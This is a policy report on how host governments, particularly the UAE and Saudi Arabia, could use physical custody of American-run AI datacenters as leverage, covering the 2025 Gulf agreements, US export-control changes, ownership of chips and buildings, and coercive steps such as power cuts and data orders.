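# Host-country custody of foreign AI datacenters as bargaining leverage

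## What does it mean to have custody of a foreign AI datacenter?

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, are mostly American, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their models run on specialised chips in very large datacenters, some of which are in other countries. Agreements that the United States announced with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia in May 2025 could put some of the largest datacenters in the Gulf. Once such a site is running, an American company depends on machines in a building that the host government can send police into or cut off from the grid.

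Physical custody is the power a host country has over a datacenter because the datacenter is on its territory. The host has custody even if it owns none of the chips. But custody gives the host leverage only if refusing its demands would leave the developer, or the government behind the developer, worse off than granting them. That depends on what the datacenter contains and who controls what it needs from outside.

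### What the building contains

Engineers often measure compute, the processing power that AI models need, by the electricity it draws. In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner estimated that the cluster that trained GPT-4 in 2022 drew about 10 megawatts and had about 25,000 chips. He expected that by 2026 the largest cluster would draw a gigawatt, as much as a large nuclear reactor produces, hold the equivalent of a million newer chips, and cost tens of billions of dollars.

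Nearly all of that electricity ends up as heat, so a site needs cooling equipment as well as transformers, backup generators and network links. Shutting these systems down is easier than seizing the chips. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities in the Middle East. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), the strikes interrupted the power supply, and water from the fire-suppression systems did further damage. A host could cut the power without drones because it already controls the grid.

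Brookings notes that a standalone Nvidia H100 chip is portable enough to smuggle, while Cerebras's WSE-3 chip is much harder to steal. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model. A thief can copy the weights without removing the original, so the owner may not notice.

The disruption a host country could cause depends on whether the datacenter is training models or running finished ones to answer requests, which is called inference. Companies have a reason to put inference near their customers because users notice delay, whereas training can happen almost anywhere with enough power. Stopping an inference site interrupts a service people are using that day, while stopping a training site delays a model still in development.

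The distinction between training and inference is hard to maintain. Aschenbrenner told Patel that companies can describe a site as inference capacity and later find it useful for training. One reason is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. Much of that work consists of running the model, so it resembles inference. Owners can also connect separate sites later. An agreement that permits only inference therefore does not guarantee that the chips will not be used for training in three years.

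### Who controls which layer

Control over a datacenter has at least four parts: control of the territory, ownership of the building and chips, daily operation, and the supply of chips and software. A different party can hold each one.

The Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud, a $3.54 billion project already in operation, is a good example. It is listed in *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government-backed AI projects that the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, updated in August 2026. An Abu Dhabi government department sponsors and owns the project, and Oracle, an American company, operates the cloud. Core42, a unit of the UAE's state-linked AI company G42, provides the underlying infrastructure, and Nvidia supplies more than 4,000 chips. The emirate could send officers into the machine hall at any time, but that alone would not give it Oracle's software updates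 or the next shipment of Nvidia chips, which needs a US export licence.

This kind of dependence is normal. Nvidia supplies chips for 45 percent of the infrastructure projects that CNAS tracks. More than three-fifths of projects disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. The share with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 percent after the CNAS index first appeared in April 2026, though some of these projects may have undisclosed foreign partners.

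The supplier country can also restrict access to software remotely. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones, so it disabled the models for everyone, including Americans. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) argues that the episode demonstrated a dependency that had previously been theoretical. The order was effective because Anthropic still controlled the weights. A host that had already copied them and held enough chips could keep running the model without anyone's permission.

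### Two legal claims on one site

An American-run datacenter in Abu Dhabi falls under the jurisdiction of two governments. Under the territorial principle, a state has jurisdiction over conduct that takes place within its borders or has substantial effects there. This is the usual basis for a government's claim over a datacenter. The nationality principle gives a state jurisdiction over its own citizens and companies even when they act abroad. Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying* explains that the US CLOUD Act compels American providers to disclose data they control wherever they store it, and that China's National Intelligence Law obliges Chinese firms to cooperate with state intelligence work at home and abroad.

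In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) made the most systematic attempt to measure how common this is. For each of 193 countries, they asked an AI search tool the same question about national computing projects, searched manually where it returned nothing clear, and checked every entry by hand. By the third quarter of 2024 they had found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries outside the United States, with a recorded value of $360 billion. They looked for each project's operator, meaning the company that ran the site or provided cloud services from it. A firm that only lent money or sold hardware did not count.

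| Operator's nationality | Share of projects | Share of investment value | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| China (including sites inside China) | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| The host country itself | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| No operator identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies run fewer than one in five projects, but theirs are the large ones. Confirmed domestic operators account for only 11 percent of the value. Richardson and colleagues put the foreign-operated share at about 53 percent, but they seem to count Chinese firms in China as foreign. Without those firms, the share is closer to half.

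They then estimated how much of the world's compute the US government could claim some jurisdiction over. By one industry estimate, 54 percent of capacity is in the United States. Adding 48 percent of the remaining 46 percent gives 0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48), or about 76 percent. Using the AI-only share of 56 percent instead of 48 percent gives about 80 percent.

These numbers are rough, as Richardson and colleagues acknowledge. They use investment value as a proxy for compute and count planned sites alongside working ones. The biggest problem is that the operators of some sites are unknown. Where the operator is known, American firms account for about 75 percent of the value, so the true American share could be well above 48 percent. But public data on Chinese datacenters is poor, which tends to inflate the American share. Data collection also ended before the Gulf agreements of May 2025, so the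 numbers leave out the sites that now cause the most worry.

More fundamentally, the 76 percent figure measures legal claims. Whether a claim leads to control depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing agreements between governments. An order from Washington binds Oracle's managers, but Emirati police can still control access to the datacenter. The host, in turn, can control access and still lack an operator. Few countries avoid this problem. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports on research that found that only the United States, China and a handful of European countries have datacenters on their own territory that are controlled by domestically owned cloud firms.

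### The danger as Aschenbrenner and Amodei described it

In an interview accompanying his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) told Patel why he thought the location of AI clusters mattered. He mainly feared theft. A dictatorship that hosted a cluster could copy the model weights much more easily, and it could pass them to China. He likened this to getting a direct copy of the atomic bomb. He also thought the host might seize the compute "when things get hot". Even if it did neither, it would still have "a lot of implicit leverage" and a seat at the table in decisions about artificial general intelligence (AGI).

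Aschenbrenner posed a hypothetical in which Gulf states hosted a quarter of all compute and seized it. The rest of the world would keep a three-to-one advantage, which he considered too thin. Patel objected that the ratio should not matter if what counts is reaching a threshold, such as enough compute to run 100 million AI researchers. Aschenbrenner answered that 33 million extremely capable ones could still do a great deal, possibly including designing new biological weapons. His answer assumes that the host has stolen the weights as well as the chips, and that it can keep the chips running without American support.

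Implicit leverage got the least explanation of the three. In that exchange Aschenbrenner did not say what a host would ask for, or why a developer would give in. Brookings explained part of the mechanism in August 2026. Datacenters are expensive and slow to replace, so if a significant part of the American AI industry came to depend on sites abroad, the hosts could gain leverage over American decisions and use it in a diplomatic dispute or a crisis. Brookings compares this to the concentration of advanced chip manufacturing in Taiwan, though it does not expect AI infrastructure to become as concentrated. On this account, a host's leverage depends on how much of the industry's infrastructure it holds, so one site among many would give it little.

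*The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, ranks the actors he worries might use powerful AI to seize or entrench power: the Chinese Communist Party, democracies that are competitive in AI, "non-democratic countries with large datacenters", and AI companies, in that order. Governments in the third group, he wrote, "could in principle expropriate the datacenters" (take them from their owners) and use the AI inside for their own ends.

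Amodei considered this a lesser danger than China because most of these countries have no company that makes frontier models. A large datacenter lets them run such a model at scale but not build the next one. A footnote adds that large sites abroad could help democracies compete with China, particularly if companies from democracies control them, and that they pose little risk unless they are very large. Even so, Amodei advised caution about putting very large datacenters in countries with weaker institutional safeguards and rule of law.

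Aschenbrenner and Amodei disagree about what a host could do with a seized datacenter. Aschenbrenner, with his ratio of three to one, sees a host with enough compute to compete in the race itself. Amodei sees a host with a powerful model that it cannot improve. Such a model is alarming for the people the host governs, and perhaps for its neighbours, but it loses value as newer models appear elsewhere. Neither passage covers a host that leaves everything running and asks for better terms.

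### The view that hosting binds the host

Many people in Washington think the dependence runs the other way, with host countries relying on the United States. Egan (2025) argued in *Global Compute and National Security* that the country that leads in deploying compute around the world will have leverage over the rules for its use. Partners that build on American technology move closer to the United States, which leaves less room for Chinese suppliers. The US government's American AI Exports Program, which opened for applications in April 2026, takes a similar approach by supporting companies that sell packages of chips, models and cloud services abroad. According to CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026), the programme's rationale is that building the world's AI infrastructure will help America shape standards and markets.

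The evidence on layers partly supports this view. CNAS (2026) observed in February that advanced chips, frontier models and cloud infrastructure remain American in origin or under American control even where local firms build and run the facilities. It also found it ironic that "sovereign AI" is sold on those terms, because many governments want sovereignty to rely less on the United States. A host that resents its dependence has a reason to look for other suppliers.

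Egan's conditions bring her closer to Aschenbrenner. She would keep frontier training in the United States and its closest allies, offer partners elsewhere compute below that level, and require safeguards so that the UAE and Saudi Arabia do not overtake the American lead. Aschenbrenner also accepted clusters in allied democracies. They disagree mainly over whether such limits would last, and his point about inference sites becoming training sites is a reason to doubt that they would.

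The host and the developer can depend on each other at the same site. The host wants the next shipment of chips and the next model, while the developer needs the power supply and a building it cannot move. Washington has the most leverage while the host is still expanding and would lose more from a missed delivery than it could gain from the machines already in its territory.

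## What did the 2025 agreements place in the Gulf, and who controls it?

Governments and companies announced the Gulf agreements during President Donald Trump's visit to the region in May 2025. A host can shut down only what is already running, so its leverage depends on how far each project has progressed. Before a datacenter can run, the US government has to permit the export of the chips, and the chips have to be delivered and installed. Most of the capacity announced for the Gulf had not completed all of these steps by early December 2026.

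### The Abu Dhabi campus

On May 15, 2025, Trump and the Emirati president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled a plan for a 5 GW AI campus covering 10 square miles in Abu Dhabi. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 builds the campus and several American companies help operate it. The compute is for US hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud services, and for other approved cloud providers. Nearly half of the world's people live within 3,200 km of the UAE, and the campus is meant to serve them without noticeable delay, which makes it an inference site, at least on paper.

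The campus came with an agreement between the two governments, the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. The UAE promised to stop advanced technology from leaking to third parties and to work with Washington to check who uses the machines. It also agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in American datacenters, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

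Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster and the first phase of the campus, was announced a week after the unveiling. OpenAI's partners are G42, Oracle, Nvidia, the network equipment maker Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Reuters puts the cost at $30 billion. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in a directory that the research group compiles from satellite images and company disclosures, gives a higher estimate of $37.9 billion.

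In the same month Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. A fifth of them, or 100,000, would go to G42 and the rest to American companies building in the country. G42 had sought the same number in earlier talks, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). Epoch AI also mentions reported agreements for 100,000 a year, but is unsure whether they cover G42, Oracle or both.

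Chip counts are easier to compare with datacenter capacity when converted to megawatts. The Saudi company Humain expects 84 MW to run about 27,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). That is about 3.1 kW per chip. At this rate, each year's reported quota of 500,000 chips would need roughly 1.6 GW, so it could fill the whole Abu Dhabi campus in a little over three years. G42's annual share of 100,000 chips would need about 310 MW and would fill Stargate UAE in about three years. These figures are rough because chip generations draw different amounts of power.

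The split addressed the fear that an Emirati company would build up a frontier-scale stock of chips, but it does little about custody. If American companies own four-fifths of the chips, the Emirati company has less compute to use as it likes, but the Emirati state has more American property that it could seize.

### Saudi Arabia's plans

Saudi Arabia launched Humain in the same month, under the ownership of the Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) reports that the state oil company Aramco has a 49 percent stake. Humain and Nvidia first planned up to 500 MW over five years. Their ambitions grew quickly. Just Security mentions a Humain press release that promised 600,000 chips over three years. In November 2025, Humain and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, announced a datacenter of about 500 MW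 in the kingdom.

Humain's projects in 2026 have been smaller and more definite. The clearest example of equipment already in operation is its joint venture with Cisco and AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor. Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026) reported in September that the venture's first AMD chips were serving customers. The partners plan to add up to 250 MW from 2027 and reach 1 GW by 2030. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reported that same month that Humain and the developer DataVolt had begun building the first 100 MW of a planned 1.5 GW campus on the Red Sea coast.

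Amazon Web Services (AWS) has made two separate commitments. *AWS commits $5.3 billion, 50MW capacity to Saudi AI Zone by 2028* (Rijo, 2026) describes one as 50 MW of AI capacity for Humain by 2028. In this arrangement, Humain is the customer of an American company. The other commitment is AWS's own $5.3 billion cloud region, a group of datacenters whose services it sells to any customer, due to launch in December 2026.

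A third deal reverses the roles. In October 2026 Humain expanded its partnership with Nvidia by up to 84 MW, including 50 MW for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). The first chips are due in the last quarter of 2026 and a newer generation in 2027.

Humain's state financing gives some idea of how far along it is. On November 8, 2026, Saudi Arabia's National Infrastructure Fund agreed to lend it up to $667 million. According to Nexithon Technologies, one loan of about $293 million pays for chips that need roughly 25 MW, and another of about $373 million pays for substations, power lines and grid connections for up to 1 GW. The kingdom is paying for up to 40 times as much grid capacity as chip capacity. Nexithon Technologies interprets this as a bet that whoever controls the grid connection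 will set the terms for everyone else. A simpler explanation is that substations take a long time to build and do not go out of date, whereas chips do. Either way, the Saudi state already controls the power supply before the foreign tenant who would need it arrives.

Adding these projects together would be a mistake because the 84 MW of Nvidia chips could end up inside one of the larger campuses, and the companies have not explained how the plans overlap.

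### The licences of November 2025

Shipping advanced chips to the announced datacenters still required US export licences, and the Commerce Department took six months to grant the first big ones. Just before Trump's visit, the department had dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden administration plan to limit chip exports by tiers of countries, but older licensing rules for the UAE and Saudi Arabia stayed in force.

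In November 2025 the United States authorised exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to G42 and Humain, with conditions on security and reporting. Accounts of this decision often leave it unclear whether the limit applied to each company or to both combined. Just Security describes the chips as enough for a 100 MW datacenter in each country. At Humain's 3.1 kilowatts per chip, 35,000 chips need about 109 MW and half as many need only 54 MW, so the description fits 35,000 for each company, or 70,000 in all, much better than a shared total. However, this is one publication's interpretation of the licences and does not settle what they permit.

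Even on a generous reading, G42 got about a third of the 100,000 chips it wanted for one year. Humain got less than a fifth of the 200,000 a year its press release implied.

Deliveries were even slower. Humain received at least some Blackwell chips in December 2025, and Saudi government services reportedly began to use them. G42 had received a "first batch" by July 2026, but neither the company nor the US government has disclosed its size. Just Security attributes the delays to disputes within the US government, worry about the UAE's relations with China, and pressure on the UAE to fulfill its investment pledges first. So for more than a year after the agreements, the United States was withholding chips that the Gulf states needed.

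### What the July 2026 rule changed

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, changed this arrangement on July 10, 2026. In *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), the bureau said the change recognized the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support for American interests, including in the war with Iran.

US export rules sort countries into groups. The UAE had been in two of them, one for countries that raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons and one for countries that raise concerns about missiles. The bureau took it out of both and put it in Country Group A:5, alongside long-standing American allies in Europe and Asia. Members of that group can receive many sensitive goods, including some military equipment, without an individual licence.

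At the time, the bureau enforced its licence requirement for AI chips mainly in certain country groups, and the UAE was leaving the group that had brought it under the requirement. That move alone would have ended the need for licences, so *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) keeps the requirement for the UAE specifically and then exempts buyers on an approved list.

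UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, are on the list, but state-owned corporations and government contractors are not. G42 and its subsidiary Core42 are on it until April 6, 2027. After that they must apply again unless they have become American companies, as they have reportedly promised to do. Eight American companies and their subsidiaries have approval with no end date: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Anthropic is not on the list. An unlisted company can ask to join, and the Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide.

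The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user have approval. OpenAI can use chips that G42 receives because both are on the list. If G42 wanted to buy chips for an unlisted tenant, it would still need a licence.

According to Just Security, the rule gives the Emirati government and G42 "near-unfettered access" to American AI technology, and G42 could now buy millions of chips. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), a law firm's analysis, stresses that the rule does not generally ease chip exports to the UAE. The rule's text supports Morgan Lewis's reading for the country as a whole. Most Emirati companies did not get easier access to chips, and even MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment company, got only a promise that the bureau would view its licence applications favourably. Just Security's reading is more accurate for G42, the company that matters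 most for the campus, but only until April 2027.

A later rule has also partly filled one gap raised in Just Security. When the UAE licences ended, so did their conditions restricting Chinese companies' remote use of the chips. On November 19, 2026, the bureau began requiring a licence to export chips anywhere in the world if the exporter knows they will go into a datacenter that provides significant compute to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the rule also covers chips whose owner changes their use after the original export.

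Saudi Arabia got no such upgrade, so Humain still depends on individual licences. Just Security expects the Saudis and others to ask for the same treatment, and Morgan Lewis expects the Emirati rule to be the template.

The United States can still restrict the UAE's purchases, but by different means. Before July 2026, American officials could delay a shipment to G42 simply by not signing a licence. To stop G42's purchases before April, they would now have to change the rule or find grounds under the general restrictions on dangerous uses and users, which still apply. Either step would be more public and harder to present as an administrative delay.

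### The plan to spread the campus out

The campus may never take the form the two presidents unveiled. In September 2026, Reuters reported that Emirati authorities were revising the plan because of Iran's attacks on the Gulf states. Four of its six sources said the project would probably become a network of datacenters across the UAE. Stargate UAE, the first phase, would stay where it is, near the Al Dhafra Air Base outside Abu Dhabi, with some changes to protect it from air attack.

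The authorities were considering putting some of the later buildings underground and the most sensitive facilities, such as those for military data, inside mountains. Other sources described drone and missile interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling. Reuters could not determine how close the new plan was to completion or how it would affect cost and schedule.

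G42 neither confirmed nor denied the report. It replied that work on the campus was progressing as planned and that it continuously reviewed the specifics in line with the security such infrastructure needs. OpenAI said only that it was making good progress with the UAE.

Spreading machines across several sites makes them harder for an enemy to destroy, but it doesn't protect a tenant from the host government, which has police and authority over the grid at every site. The new defences could make tenants more dependent on the host. A company whose machines sit in an Emirati mountain behind Emirati interceptors needs the state for their physical safety as well as for electricity.

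### Is the first 200 MW running?

The public evidence does not show that the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE is operating. G42 has long said it would start in 2026, and Reuters repeated that schedule in September. In late October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) noted that the company had still not given a date.

Epoch AI's entry, updated on November 23, 2026, lists the site as under construction, with a current power of zero. Epoch AI forecasts that the first two buildings, of about 100 MW each, will be operational on December 1, 2026. It based that date on a comparison with a similar datacenter in the emirate of Ajman, which was itself more than a year late. The group's most recent high-resolution image is from November 16, 2025, when both buildings were only partly complete. The image predates the war, which, according to Just Security, has almost certainly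 slowed construction.

Some of OpenAI's models already run in the UAE. In November 2026 Abu Dhabi's government was using them in a pilot project to check food import applications against its regulations. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*, reports that the computing is done in datacenters inside the country, through what OpenAI calls its local inference service, but does not name the sites. A service for one government pilot could run on a small number of chips in an older building, so it is not evidence about Stargate UAE.

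Epoch AI's median estimate is that the site will reach its full gigawatt in January 2028. Epoch assumed that eight more buildings would follow the first two, but had seen no clear sign of work on them by November 2025.

### Who owns and runs what

The table lists the roles at each project separately. "Undisclosed" means that the party is not named in the companies' and governments' announcements or in the reporting on them. A company building a site does not necessarily own the land.

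| Project and status | Land and building | Chips | Operator | Tenant or user | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE-US AI Campus, 5 GW, planned | G42 builds; title undisclosed | Reported split: one-fifth G42, the rest American companies | G42 with American companies | US hyperscalers and approved cloud providers | Nuclear, solar and gas; supplier undisclosed |
| Stargate UAE, 1 GW, under construction | G42 builds; title undisclosed | Probably G42, according to Epoch AI | OpenAI and Oracle | OpenAI | As for the campus |
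| OpenAI's local inference service, UAE, running | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | OpenAI runs the service; site operator undisclosed | Abu Dhabi government, among others | Undisclosed |
| Humain's Nvidia expansion, up to 84 MW, planned | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | 50 MW for an unnamed American customer | Undisclosed |
| AWS capacity for Humain, 50 MW, due by 2028 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | AWS | Humain | Undisclosed |
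| AWS's Saudi cloud region, due December 2026 | Undisclosed | Presumably AWS | AWS | AWS's cloud customers | Undisclosed |
| Humain, AMD and Cisco venture, first chips running | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Unnamed customers | Undisclosed |
| Humain and DataVolt at Oxagon, first 100 MW under construction | Humain and DataVolt build; title undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
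| Humain and xAI, about 500 MW, announced | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | xAI | Undisclosed |

Chip ownership is the most useful fact for judging a host's leverage, because chips make up a large part of a datacenter's cost and their owner would bear the loss in a seizure. But who owns the chips is mostly guesswork. Even for Stargate UAE, the best-documented case, Epoch AI names only a "likely" owner.

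Epoch AI's guess that G42 owns the chips in Stargate UAE is also hard to reconcile with the reported chip split. If American companies own four-fifths of the imported chips, it is odd for G42 to own those in the flagship American project. Perhaps Stargate UAE uses up G42's share and the American companies fill later buildings. Or the split may have described who uses the chips rather than who owns them. The answer changes how much the American side has at risk in Abu Dhabi by tens of billions of dollars.

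### Renting from G42 and owning a site

Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, who controls G42, is the UAE's national security adviser, a brother of the president and chairman of the state council on AI. By renting from G42, OpenAI is in effect renting from a member of the government that polices the site.

In one respect, this makes OpenAI safer than an owner would be. If G42 owns the building and the chips, OpenAI's property there consists of model weights, data and contractual rights. A government that seized the hardware would be taking it from its own national security adviser's company. OpenAI would lose the capacity and any prepaid rent, and would have to find replacement machines in a tight market, but G42 would bear most of the cluster's cost. If OpenAI had financed the cluster itself, it would lose that investment too.

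A tenant is more exposed to quiet pressure than an owner. To pressure an owner, a government has to use its official powers, such as sending officials, changing a regulation or ordering the grid operator to cut the supply. A landlord can ask for a higher rent, offer the next building to someone else, or be slow to repair a cooling system, and any of these might be ordinary business. OpenAI could be negotiating a renewal with G42 without knowing whether a demand was commercial or came from the state, and it would have trouble persuading Washington to treat a rent dispute as a hostile act.

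An American company that imports its own chips has a more secure supply than one that relies on G42 to buy them, and it also has more to lose. If G42 buys chips for OpenAI to use, the purchases depend on G42's exemption, which expires in April 2027. If OpenAI receives and uses its own chips, it can rely on an approval with no end date.

AWS is probably closer to an owner than a tenant in its Saudi cloud region, since it is committing $5.3 billion and will run the region under its own name. Saudi officials could still cut the power, but they would have no rental contract to use as leverage unless AWS leases its buildings from a state company. AWS has not disclosed such a lease.

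Abu Dhabi has other dealings with OpenAI that do not depend on custody. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with the emirate's government and its sovereign investor Mubadala, and a five-year agreement with G42's subsidiary Inception42 to sell its models in the UAE. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) adds that funds from the region were reportedly discussing a part in an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. The emirate could then be OpenAI's landlord, customer and shareholder at once. A seizure would wreck the other two relationships and damage any investment it held. Negotiating firmly over the next lease would put much less at risk.

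## What could a host government do, and what would it gain?

A host government has many ways to hurt a foreign developer, but few of them give the host any computing power. Cutting the electricity, for example, denies the developer its compute, but the host can't use the chips either. To use them itself, the host needs engineers, spare parts, software and a model, as well as control of the building. Some milder measures bring the host money or information while the developer keeps operating.

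The table lists steps roughly from mildest to most severe, for a large site that is already running. The timings are rough estimates.

| Step | How fast it works | Reversible? | Could it pass as ordinary regulation? | What the host receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaying permits or visas | Weeks to years | Yes, apart from the lost time | Very easily | Nothing directly |
| Raising power prices or taxes | From the next bill or tax year | Yes | Easily, if all large users pay | Money |
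| Ordering access to data | Days to months | No, once officials have the data | Yes, if existing law allows it | Information |
| Restricting network links | Minutes to hours | Yes | Yes, on security grounds | Nothing directly |
| Cutting power | At once, or when backup fuel runs out | Yes | Yes, during a shortage | Electricity for other users |
| Excluding foreign staff | Days to issue the order, perhaps weeks to take effect | Partly, since staff may not return | Partly, as a security or local-hiring rule | Nothing, unless local staff can take over |
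| Taking over the site | Hours to days | Yes, if the host returns it intact | Hardly, though a forced sale might | The building, machines and contents |
| Running the chips for itself | Weeks for simple work, much longer for large training runs | Yes for the machines, no for any copied data or model | No | Working compute |

### Permits, prices and taxes

Permit delays have little effect on machines that are already running but matter more for new buildings. In Abu Dhabi, only the first gigawatt of a planned five is under construction. *AI Data Center Buildout* (2026), a guide for investors by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, points out that a government has more practical leverage after investors have spent their money, because a campus that depends on one grid connection and one water system cannot move.

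Quinn Emanuel gives two examples of governments restricting datacenters through ordinary regulation. Ireland's energy regulator stopped new datacenter connections around Dublin in 2021 and effectively lifted the ban only in December 2025. New sites there must now have enough of their own generation or batteries to match the power they import. Singapore stopped new construction in 2019 over concerns about energy consumption and began to allow some again in 2022. A government that wanted to coerce a developer could announce the same policy as Singapore and cite the same concerns about energy. The UAE would have a plausible case, since the Abu Dhabi campus at full capacity could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

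A host government could raise money without interfering with the machines by charging more for power. A site drawing 1 GW constantly uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so each extra US cent per kilowatt-hour would cost its operator about $88 million a year. An increase of five cents would bring in about $440 million a year, or about 1.5 percent of the $30 billion that Stargate UAE reportedly costs to build. Charging only American tenants more would look like pressure, but the host could instead impose a surcharge on all very large datacenters, which would look like energy policy even if most of the tenants were American.

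Governments have changed such terms after investors had committed. Italy guaranteed solar producers their tariffs for twenty years, then cut the tariffs for existing installations by 17 to 25 percent. In Abu Dhabi, though, the higher bill might go to G42 first. If G42 owns Stargate UAE's building and chips, a contract whose terms are not public would determine whether OpenAI paid any of the increase.

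### Data orders and network restrictions

Both Gulf governments have used the threat of denial to get information before. In 2010 they objected that Research in Motion, the Canadian maker of BlackBerry phones, sent users' data to servers abroad. Saudi Arabia suspended BlackBerry email, messaging and mobile internet around noon on August 6 and restored them by evening, according to AsiaNews' *BlackBerry block lifted indicating agreement between Riyadh and Rim* (2010). The next day a Saudi official told the Associated Press (2010) that the two sides had reached a deal to put a BlackBerry server inside the kingdom so that the government could monitor messages.

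The UAE threatened to suspend BlackBerry services on October 11 unless the company found a way to put encrypted servers in the country. Shortly before the deadline, the UAE's telecoms regulator declared BlackBerry compliant with Emirati rules and dropped the threat. The Mail & Guardian noted that the announcement gave no details of the agreement. The UAE's deadline and the other country's brief block apparently won concessions, and both governments could say they were enforcing their own rules.

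In 2010 the governments were trying to get servers moved onto their territory. An AI datacenter is already there, so a host could start by ordering the company to hand over data. Brookings warns that governments may have lawful-access powers to compel companies to disclose data or alter their operations. At an inference site, the most obvious target would be records of what people and businesses asked the model. Many of those customers could be outside the host country. The Abu Dhabi campus, for example, is meant to serve a large part of the world.

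Blocking the site's outside connections would work faster than a data order but would give the host no information. An inference site could no longer serve customers abroad, though its machines would be unharmed. A training run might continue for a while if its data were already on site, but engineers abroad could no longer monitor it. Slowing the connections would be harder to prove than blocking them, and might still drive away customers who notice the delay.

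### Cutting the power

Abu Dhabi's own energy companies control the datacenters' electricity supply. TAQA, the emirate's national energy company, is building a 1 GW gas plant at Al Dhafra to power datacenters, and its transmission arm will build the grid links. Emirates Water and Electricity Company (EWEC), the emirate's sole supplier of electricity, has signed a 24-year contract to buy the plant's power. The plant should start in 2027, according to MEES, an energy news service. If the government cut off the datacenters, EWEC would still have that contract and would need other customers for the electricity.

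Kazakhstan showed how quickly a state grid operator can act. The country had welcomed cryptocurrency miners, who run warehouses full of specialised computers, after China banned them. By August 2021 it had the world's second-largest mining industry and was short of electricity. In a memo dated January 21, 2022, the grid operator gave miners three days' notice that it was cancelling their supply from January 24 until the end of the month, according to CoinDesk's *Kazakh Crypto Miners Cut Off From Electricity Supply Until End of January* (2022). The shortage was real, since a blackout hit parts of the country the day after the cut began, as Bloomberg's *Kazakhstan Unplugged Bitcoin Miners Before Blackout Hit Region* (2022) reported.

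In this case denial benefited the host directly by freeing electricity for other users. It also gave miners a reason to leave. Even before the cut, one firm had announced it was moving a mining farm out of southern Kazakhstan because of shortages, according to *Kazakhstan welcomed the Bitcoin miners that China banned* (McGregor, 2021). An AI developer would find it much harder to move a large cluster, and a hostile host could stop the equipment at the border.

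A closer comparison is the Finnish datacenter of Yandex, a Russian search company. The site lost grid power on April 25, 2022, two months after Russia invaded Ukraine. Yandex was not under sanctions. Its wind-power supplier had ended a contract meant to run until 2026, and Yandex could not find another seller, according to The Register's *Off the grid, Day 10* (2022). The local network company said Finnish law then required it to disconnect the site. Diesel generators kept the 40 MW datacenter running at about one-fifth of its capacity, according to Datacenter Dynamics' *Yandex seeks new electricity contract as Finland data center runs on diesel*.

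Neither account reports an order from the Finnish government, so Yandex is not a proven case of state coercion. It does show that a host could get the same result through commercial contracts. A government with influence over every local electricity supplier could leave a datacenter without a contract and call it a private dispute. Finland gained no compute from the cut, and the town of Mäntsälä lost much of the waste heat that the datacenter had supplied to its homes. The local utility burned gas and light fuel oil to replace it.

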